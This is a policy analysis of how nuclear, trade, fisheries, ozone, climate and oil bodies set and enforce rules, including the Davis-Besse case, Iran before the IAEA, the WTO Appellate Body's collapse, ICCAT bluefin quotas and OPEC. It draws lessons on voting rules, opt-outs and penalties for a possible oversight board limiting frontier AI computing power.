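In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991. They measured the risk of an unplanned outage, because most such outages start with an emergency shutdown that strains the equipment and can lead to something worse. Across 5,349 periods of continuous operation, the average length rose from 26 days before 1980 to 33 days from 1980 to 1985 and 53 days from 1986 to 1991.

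Those averages include planned shutdowns, so David and colleagues estimated the risk of unplanned ones separately, allowing for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. The risk fell substantially, mostly after 1985 and mostly at plants that had been among the worst.

This pattern fits INPO's focus on poor performers, but it doesn't isolate INPO's effect. Every nuclear utility had joined by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC had also tightened its inspections and demanded better training and control rooms. Some of the worst plants would probably have improved anyway, because a few unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

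Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while idle. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after regulated utilities sold reactors to independent companies, which suggests that commercial incentives can help. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in this line of research and found a much smaller and less certain effect. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to several causes, including utilities' safety culture, INPO and the NRC.

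The most serious failure since then involved both INPO and its backstop, the NRC. In 2001 NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that they drafted an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Workers later found a hole the size of a football in the steel of the reactor vessel. Greenpeace cites the incident as a reason not to copy INPO, which had not prevented it and kept its findings from the public. James Ellis, who headed INPO in 2010, has called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

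King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and suggest that a self-regulating industry needs sanctions from outsiders who know enough to judge its members. The comparison is reasonable, but the two industries differ in other ways. There were few nuclear utilities and most faced little competition, so they could lend inspectors to one another without losing customers. An AI laboratory would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks examining its systems.

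### Iran before the IAEA's board

When a member government breaks the rules, other governments are usually the last resort for enforcing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them. Inspectors report suspected breaches to the agency's director general, who passes the reports to a board of 35 states. If the board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can withdraw technical help, suspend the state's membership privileges and report the state to the Security Council.

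The board tries to work by consensus, but it can find a country non-compliant by a simple majority of those voting for or against. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. Both bodies have dealt with the case of Iran, which had concealed nuclear work for years.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
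|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | IAEA board: is Iran in non-compliance? | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | IAEA board: report Iran to the Security Council? | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2006 | Security Council: impose the first sanctions? | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2010 | Security Council: impose wider sanctions? | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| June 2025 | IAEA board: is Iran in non-compliance again? | 19 | 3 | 11 |
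| September 2025 | Security Council: keep sanctions lifted? | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Venezuela cast the only vote against the 2005 finding. Under a consensus rule, its objection alone would have blocked the finding. Russia and China abstained that year, but they voted to report Iran in 2006 and later supported sanctions. Without their cooperation, the board's finding would have had little effect. In 2011 the board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Council, but the Council took no action because Russia and China were opposed.

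In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks had probably done more economic damage than the UN sanctions. The UN Security Council expected that Russia or China might later veto new sanctions, so it arranged for the old ones to return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could no longer protect Iran by blocking a resolution.

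The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, but did not report it to the Council. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States later joined the attacks, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule that sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. The resolution to keep them lifted failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned in late September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected their legality.

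The reversed default could formally restore the sanctions, but it couldn't make Russia and China enforce them or restore the inspectors' access. A dispute over sanctions could likewise leave an AI board knowing less than before if it depended on a developer's cooperation for its information.

North Korea escaped more completely. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that banned it from having nuclear weapons, and it tested one in 2006. Its government accepted the loss of trade and aid in order to have them.

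### The WTO: automatic rulings and a missing court

The WTO's procedure is more automatic than the IAEA's. Under its reverse consensus rule, a ruling is adopted unless all members agree to reject it, so the winner of a dispute can secure adoption alone. The same rule applies when a member requests a panel to hear its complaint or permission to retaliate against a government that hasn't complied. If the parties disagree about the amount of retaliation, arbitrators set it.

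The WTO penalizes a member by allowing the injured member to raise tariffs or withdraw other benefits, and it collects no fines. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the size of the injured member's economy. In October 2019, after a dispute over subsidies for Airbus, the WTO let the United States impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and the tariffs began within days.

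Antigua and Barbuda had a much harder time against the United States. It won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to withhold benefits worth $21 million a year. Raising tariffs would have hurt its own shoppers more than American exporters, so the arbitrators let it suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead. The WTO gave final permission in 2013, but years later Antigua still hadn't used it. Although the two countries had the same legal rights, only the larger one could use them to put effective economic pressure on its opponent.

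Reverse consensus did not apply to appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Governments made these by ordinary consensus, and from 2017 the United States refused to approve any. It objected that the Appellate Body had missed deadlines and created obligations that governments had never accepted. The body had seven seats and needed three members to decide an appeal. As members' terms ran out, it fell below three in December 2019 and could no longer hear new appeals.

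A government that loses before a WTO panel can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The WTO can't adopt the ruling until the appeal is over, and no one can hear the appeal. The United States did this after losing cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs, and Indonesia did it after losing to the European Union over nickel exports. By refusing to approve new judges, the United States gave every losing government back the veto that reverse consensus was meant to remove.

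A proposal to fill the vacancies, eventually backed by 130 members, has failed repeatedly because the dispute rules don't provide for a vote when consensus fails. The European Union, China and others agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but this can't bind governments that stay out. A clause such as one keeping judges in office until members agreed on their successors could have prevented the breakdown. An AI board whose founders appoint members by consensus would need a similar clause, or a developer could disable the board by blocking appointments, without voting against a penalty.

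### Backstops and members too large to punish

Of the five bodies, only Responsible Care had no government or other body that could enforce its rules, and it has the weakest evidence of changing its members' behavior. Five cases can't establish how much of this difference is due to having an enforcer, partly because governments are more likely to supervise an industry they already take seriously. The cases do show that an enforcer may fail to act. The NRC hesitated over Davis-Besse, the Security Council took no action on Syria, and Antigua never used its right to retaliate.

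Larger members also have less need to remain in an organization. A small broker can't survive without FINRA, but the United States can block the WTO's appeals system and still trade with almost everyone. The IAEA's rules are similarly unequal. The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five states that the nuclear treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so the states with the most dangerous technology face the lightest inspections and can veto the penalties.

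The IAEA's board has also been gentler with some states than with others. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. It had grounds for leniency, because South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were tiny, but critics suspected that South Korea's alliance with the United States had helped.

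An oversight board for frontier AI would have almost no small members. If five developers each paid a fifth of its budget and the board expelled one, it would lose that money and its access to the developer's models. The Kyoto Protocol's penalties also showed that a sanction is of little use against a member that can avoid it by leaving. INPO's approach would suit such a board better, because INPO keeps a failing plant in the organization, inspects it more often and refers its case to a regulator that can shut it down.

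## Bodies that set and divide limits: fish, ozone, carbon and oil

Nuclear inspectors and trade judges only have to decide whether a member has broken a rule. A body that allocates limits must also decide how much of an activity to allow and how to divide that amount among members who each want more. Governments have tried this with fish, ozone-destroying chemicals, greenhouse gases and oil, with very different results. They almost eliminated the worst ozone-destroying chemicals, nearly lost a tuna stock that later recovered, and for decades pumped more oil than their own quotas allowed.

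### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Scientists at the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) estimate the size of each stock and advise how much fleets can safely catch. ICCAT's member governments then set a total quota and divide it. Most Atlantic bluefin belong to the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean stock, which boats supplying the sushi trade had badly depleted by the mid-2000s. The table shows figures for that stock in tonnes.

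| Fishing year | Scientists' advice | Quota | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 25,000 | 32,000 | About 50,000 (estimated) |
| 2007 | About 15,000 | 29,500 | About 61,000 (estimated) |
| 2009 | 8,000–15,000 | 22,000 | About 20,000 (reported) |
| 2010 | Consistent with the quota | 13,500 | About 11,000 (reported) |
| 2012 | Consistent with the quota | 12,900 | About 11,000 (reported) |
| 2026 | Formula agreed in advance | 48,403 | Not yet known |

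The 1999 advice and quota come from a timeline by WWF (2010), which campaigned against the quotas. The 2009 advice comes from Softpedia's *It set unsustainable fishing quotas, ignoring scientific warnings*. ICCAT's scientists no longer believed the official reports, so they estimated the 1999 and 2007 catches from the number of boats and how much each could catch.

Governments set the early quotas above the advice, and the fleets then exceeded them. ICCAT's own scientists admitted that the limits "were not respected", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Mind the Gap* (2011). Too many boats made the problem worse. WWF's *Race for the last bluefin* estimated that the Mediterranean's large net-fishing boats alone could catch twice the quota for all types of gear. A government whose fleet has borrowed to buy boats will struggle to support a quota that keeps half of them in port. Developers that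 have borrowed to build data centres could put similar pressure on a body that limits training.

In November 2006 the United States demanded the first roll-call vote in ICCAT's history to try to block a European proposal that it considered too weak. It lost by ten votes to eight. Majority voting did not protect the stock because most of the voters were countries that fished it.

ICCAT adopted a recovery plan that year, but the fleets exceeded the quota in its first season. Members had to make up for the excess by catching less later. In 2008 and 2009 ICCAT tightened inspections, cut the season for large net boats to one month and ordered members to shrink their fleets, according to CITES's *Summary of Measures Taken Historically by ICCAT for Bluefin Tuna*. It also reduced the planned quota for 2010 from 19,950 to 13,500 tonnes, which its chairman called "in full conformity with the scientific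 advice" in a report carried by Infosamak (2009).

The estimated spawning stock rose from about 150,000 tonnes in the mid-2000s to 585,000 in 2013, although such counts are uncertain. It is hard to say which change helped most, because ICCAT lowered the quota, improved enforcement and reduced the fleet at nearly the same time, and several good breeding years probably helped too. A proposal to ban international trade in bluefin failed in March 2010, but it also gave fishing countries a strong reason to show that ICCAT could do its job.

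Better records made cheating easier to detect. In the 1990s ICCAT began to require a document with each bluefin import, and in 1997 it found large differences between these documents and the reported catches. But fish eaten in the country that caught them had no such document, and the documents could not show how many fish were fattening in cages. In 2007 ICCAT adopted a system meant to cover every catch. A register of AI chips based on exports would similarly miss chips that a country makes and uses at home.

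Since 2022 ICCAT has set the bluefin quota through a management procedure. SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* describes this as a set of catch levels agreed in advance for each level of the stock. The quota for 2026–2028 is 19.3 percent higher than the previous one, according to ICCAT (2025). The procedure sets the total, but governments still have to divide it. In 2025 this required the consent of all 55 members, according to The Log's *U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting* (2025). ISSF complained in *Mixed Results at ICCAT 2025* (2025) that the bargaining left too little time for other reforms.

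Countries can find it hard to agree even on the formula. In 2026 Japan proposed an automatic rule for Pacific bluefin, but Mexico objected that western Pacific countries might catch more than planned. South Korea then demanded a larger share. According to Fishnews' *Страны — добытчики тунца пришли к компромиссу* (2026), the countries kept the existing proportions for the main quota increase but gave South Korea extra fish from the unused 2025 quota.

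### Consensus, voting and the right to object

ICCAT's treaty lets members exempt themselves from a decision by objecting to it, and if most members object, the decision binds nobody. A majority can therefore adopt a limit without driving the minority out, but members who accept the limit benefit less from it when others opt out. Members failed to agree on how to share the 2007 quota, and Libya and Turkey set their own shares. According to Pick-upau's *The future looks bleak for Mediterranean* (2007), this would have allowed a total catch of 32,414 tonnes, about a tenth more than the quota.

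Objecting can also be a way to bargain. In May 2026 the Indian Ocean's tuna commission brought several long-term objectors back under its limits on yellowfin tuna. It set a quota 11 percent below the current catch, but let coastal states expand their fisheries, according to an industry account in Baird Maritime's *Europeche* (2026). The returning objectors were probably among those states, in which case staying out helped them win a larger share.

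The body that manages South Pacific fisheries makes it harder for members to opt out of its decisions. A member can object only if a decision discriminates against it unjustifiably or conflicts with the law, and it must propose an alternative that protects the fish equally well. An independent panel then reviews the objection. In 2013 Russia objected because it had received no share of the jack mackerel quota. The panel agreed that this was discriminatory, but let Russia fish only if other members were going to leave part of the quota uncaught.

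The commission for southern bluefin tuna can make decisions only if all its members agree. They could not agree on a quota for several years after 1997, and Japan caught extra fish under what it called an experimental programme. In 2011, still under the unanimity rule, the commission adopted a formula for setting quotas, and the stock has since grown. Once members have agreed on a formula, it may matter more than the voting rule, but under unanimity any member can delay that agreement.

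Comparisons across fisheries bodies do not isolate the effect of voting rules. Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly (2010) scored 18 of these bodies, which averaged 57 percent for their rules on paper and 49 percent for the state of their fish stocks. But the bodies differ in members, wealth and species as well as in how they vote. Some bodies that can vote rarely do. ICCAT worked for decades before its first roll-call vote, so classifying it by its written rules would count many consensus decisions as majority ones.

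Broad agreement can be slow to reach. Supporters of a stricter ban on shark finning spent 18 years asking ICCAT to require boats to land sharks with their fins attached, which makes illegal catches easier to identify. The compromise of 24 November 2026 still lets fleets cut fins off at sea and match them to carcasses with tags or ropes, according to Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* (2026).

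### A scientific ceiling in American fisheries

In the United States, eight regional councils propose fishing rules for federal waters by majority vote, and many of their members work in the fishing industry. A law passed in 2006 forbids councils from setting an annual catch limit above the level their scientific committees recommend, which they could previously treat as advice. If the scientists estimate that catching more than 1,000 tonnes would be overfishing and recommend 900 to allow for error, the council can set the limit at 700 but not at 950.

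The requirement took effect in 2010 for stocks that were being fished too heavily and in 2011 for most others. The National Marine Fisheries Service, the federal agency in charge, reported overfishing in 17 percent of the stocks it could assess in 2007 and 6 percent in 2023. The share of stocks that were depleted fell less, from 24 to 18 percent, because a stock can take many years to recover and may suffer from warmer water or pollution in the meantime.

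Those figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the ceiling, because the same law also required annual limits, measures to deal with catches above them and faster action against overfishing. The government also gave fishermen individual shares of the quota in more fisheries, which reduced the race to catch fish before others did. Alaska provides some further evidence for the ceiling. The council that manages fishing off its coast had long followed its scientists' limits and had few overfished stocks, though the waters there are also unusually productive.

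A scientific catch limit can be wrong. A 2008 assessment suggested that cod in the Gulf of Maine were recovering, but a 2011 assessment found them severely depleted, and officials cut the 2013 quota by 77 percent. The fishery councils also appoint the members of their scientific committees, so an industry that can't overrule the scientists has a reason to influence who is appointed. A similar rule for AI would need independent appointments. It would also need wide safety margins, because estimates of what a new model can do are probably less reliable than estimates of fish stocks.

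### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its original text, available on EUR-Lex, required industrial countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels. A country could exceed its production limit by up to 15 percent of its 1986 level to supply developing countries or to let producers consolidate their factories. Basing the limits on past use favoured the largest users, but this advantage shrank as the limits fell towards zero.

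Governments can tighten an existing limit without negotiating a new treaty.

1. A proposal reaches the member governments at least six months before their meeting.
2. They try to agree by consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt it, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry.
3. The vote must also include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, under an amendment agreed in London in 1990 and published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.
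4. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, as the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records.

If 140 developing countries and 50 others voted, a proposal would need 127 votes, including at least 71 from the developing countries and 26 from the others, so neither group could impose a limit on the other.

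In 1995 the members used the procedure to reduce the limit on HCFCs, which had begun to replace CFCs. A country's HCFC allowance included a percentage of the CFCs it had consumed in 1989, and the members cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. That part of every industrial country's allowance fell by about a tenth, and no legislature had to approve the change. However, controlling new chemicals requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

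The members have adopted these adjustments by consensus, without needing the two-thirds vote. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

### Aid, exemptions and cheap substitutes

The protocol's members usually offer help to a country that misses its target before they consider a penalty. A committee asks what went wrong and recommends a plan. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members supported continued aid but restricted its CFC exports, and donors later paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Developing countries had ten more years than industrial ones to meet the first limits, and a fund financed by richer countries paid much of the extra cost of complying.

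Members of the Montreal Protocol also could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out and had no factories of its own would have lost most of its suppliers.

Even after a ban, a country could ask for an exemption if it had no practical substitute for an important use. Expert panels reviewed the requests and the member governments decided them, usually year by year. Some CFCs remained in use in asthma inhalers this way. The exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes, were much more contentious. In 2005, when industrial countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States received exemptions equal to about 37 percent of its 1991 consumption. Most of the methyl bromide exemptions later ended as farmers found alternatives.

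A sceptic could say the Montreal Protocol succeeded mainly because replacing CFCs was cheap. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries cut their emissions in the late 1980s before the treaty required it, which suggests they would have made some of the cuts anyway. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell the substitutes.

But substitutes were not always cheap or ready in 1987, and companies had more reason to develop them once they knew their competitors would lose access to CFCs too. The methyl bromide exemptions suggest that both explanations are partly right. The same voting rule and penalties applied to CFCs and methyl bromide, yet governments allowed far more delay for methyl bromide, where farmers said substitutes were worse or more expensive.

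### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol gave most industrial countries a limit on greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012, usually based on their emissions in 1990. Governments negotiated the limits country by country and could buy unused allowances from one another. The protocol's compliance committee had one branch that gave advice and another that enforced the rules (UNFCCC, 2005).

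If a country exceeded its limit, the enforcement branch could suspend its right to sell allowances, require a plan for complying and deduct 1.3 times the excess from its next allowance. A country that emitted 110 million tonnes against an allowance of 100 million would have 13 million tonnes deducted. Over five years, the extra 30 percent is equivalent to compound interest of a little over 5 percent a year.

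The main weakness was that countries negotiated their own next limits, so a country that expected a deduction could demand a looser limit or refuse to accept a new one. The penalties may also not have been legally binding, because the protocol required an amendment to make them so, and governments instead adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision.

The branch could enforce reporting rules more easily. Another decision published by the UNFCCC (2005) allowed a country to take part in trading only if it reported its emissions properly. In 2008 the branch suspended Greece from trading because of problems with its emissions records, and restored its rights later that year after Greece fixed them. This penalty took effect at once and withheld something the country could use.

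Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below the 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the protocol, and its environment minister said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, just before the first commitment period ended, so the protocol's enforcement branch never ruled on whether Canada had met its limit. The penalty for missing the limit was probably not the only reason Canada left, because the United States had never ratified the protocol and Canada's government objected to limits that did not bind its largest trading partner.

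Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, nine of them with the help of allowances they bought. Compliance was easier than this suggests, because emissions in former communist countries had collapsed before the protocol was signed and the 2008 financial crisis reduced them elsewhere.

### OPEC's quotas

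The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) sets production quotas to influence the price of oil, so its purpose differs from that of a safety body. But its members are also tempted to free-ride on one another's restraint. Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* compares members' production with their quotas from 1982 to 2009.

As a group, OPEC's nine main members exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time, by 10 percent on average. Algeria exceeded its quota in every month, the United Arab Emirates in 96 percent of months and Iran, the most compliant, in 72 percent. Changes in the quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the monthly changes in the group's production. After allowing for differences such as reserve size and investment risk, Colgan also found that members used up their reserves no more slowly than similar countries outside OPEC.

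In a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi points out that OPEC may set quotas low because it expects cheating. Colgan accepts that this weakens the evidence on overproduction. The weak link between changes in quotas and changes in output is harder to explain by expected cheating. Colgan's results do not rule out that Saudi Arabia restrains its own production to raise prices, and some of his evidence weakly supports this.

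OPEC decides by consensus, so its members had agreed to the quotas they exceeded. In Maggi and Morelli's model, unanimity makes compliance easy because no member has to act against its own interest. This reasoning does not hold for OPEC, because a member can favour a limit on everyone and still gain by secretly exceeding its own.

OPEC+, the wider group that includes Russia, now asks members that overproduce to compensate with later cuts. According to Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026), four countries planned cuts that would reach 829,000 barrels a day in June 2026. One of them, the UAE, left on 1 May with some of its cuts still to come.

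The compensation was too small to explain the UAE's departure. *No more quotas* (The National, 2026) reports that the country had expanded its production capacity by nearly 40 percent in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, but its quota was 3.4 million. The UAE had also disputed the group's estimate of its capacity. Qatar and Angola had already left, according to *UAE quits OPEC in blow to cartel* (Ziady, Salem and Tamimi, 2026).

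Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that OPEC+ has postponed its review of members' capacity and its decision on future quotas to June 2027. If greater capacity leads to a larger quota, countries have a reason to drill wells they are not yet allowed to use. Developers would likewise have a reason to buy more chips if a limit on AI training were divided among them according to the chips they owned.

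### How closely AI computing power fits

| Body | Ability to measure use | Decision rule | Right to opt out | Penalty | Side payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCAT | Poor before it tracked every catch | Usually consensus, with voting possible | Formal objection | Smaller later quotas or import bans | Extra quota in bargaining |
| US fishery councils | Fairly good | Majority vote under a scientific ceiling | None | Closures or smaller later limits | None built into the limits |
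| Montreal Protocol | Good, because few factories made CFCs | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote with both groups in favour | Only by leaving, for tighter existing limits | Loss of aid or trade rights | Fund for developing countries |
| Kyoto Protocol | Fairly good | Each country's consent to its own limit | Withdrawal | Deduction from the next allowance | Income from selling allowances |
| OPEC | Good for output, disputed for capacity | Consensus | Withdrawal, and some members have had no quota | Promised later cuts | None built into the quotas |

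Computing power is most like CFCs in that few companies make the essential product. Inspectors could begin with chip factories, as the ozone regulators did with chemical plants. But a chip works for years after its sale, and its owner can use it to train a new model or run an old one. An oversight board would therefore need to monitor chip use as well as sales.

A tuna quota still caps the same tonnage when boats improve, but a fixed compute ceiling limits AI less as algorithms improve. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the best model for tightening such a ceiling regularly, but its requirement for a majority in each of two groups of countries would be less useful. If the United States and China each formed a group, each would have a veto.

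An opt-out would do more damage in AI than it did in the bluefin fishery. Libya and Turkey could add only about a tenth to the permitted catch, but one leading developer might control a large share of all frontier training. A developer that opted out could also extend its lead while the others kept to their limits. The UAE had a similar reason to leave OPEC, since it could sell more oil while the remaining members limited their production.

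Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol come closest to a penalty that might work for AI, because a country or developer that imports advanced chips can't easily replace them. The restrictions would be much less effective against the United States or a country that made its own chips. Deductions from a later allowance would deter few developers who expected the AI race to be over by then.

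The Montreal fund paid countries for equipment and substitutes that cost far less than the profits a leading AI developer might expect. Similar payments could persuade countries with little computing power to accept a limit, particularly if they received access to models or chips in return, but would be less likely to persuade the leading developer. DuPont could sell another refrigerant when it stopped selling CFCs. A developer held below the frontier could keep earning money from its existing models, but it would have no equally valuable model to sell instead.
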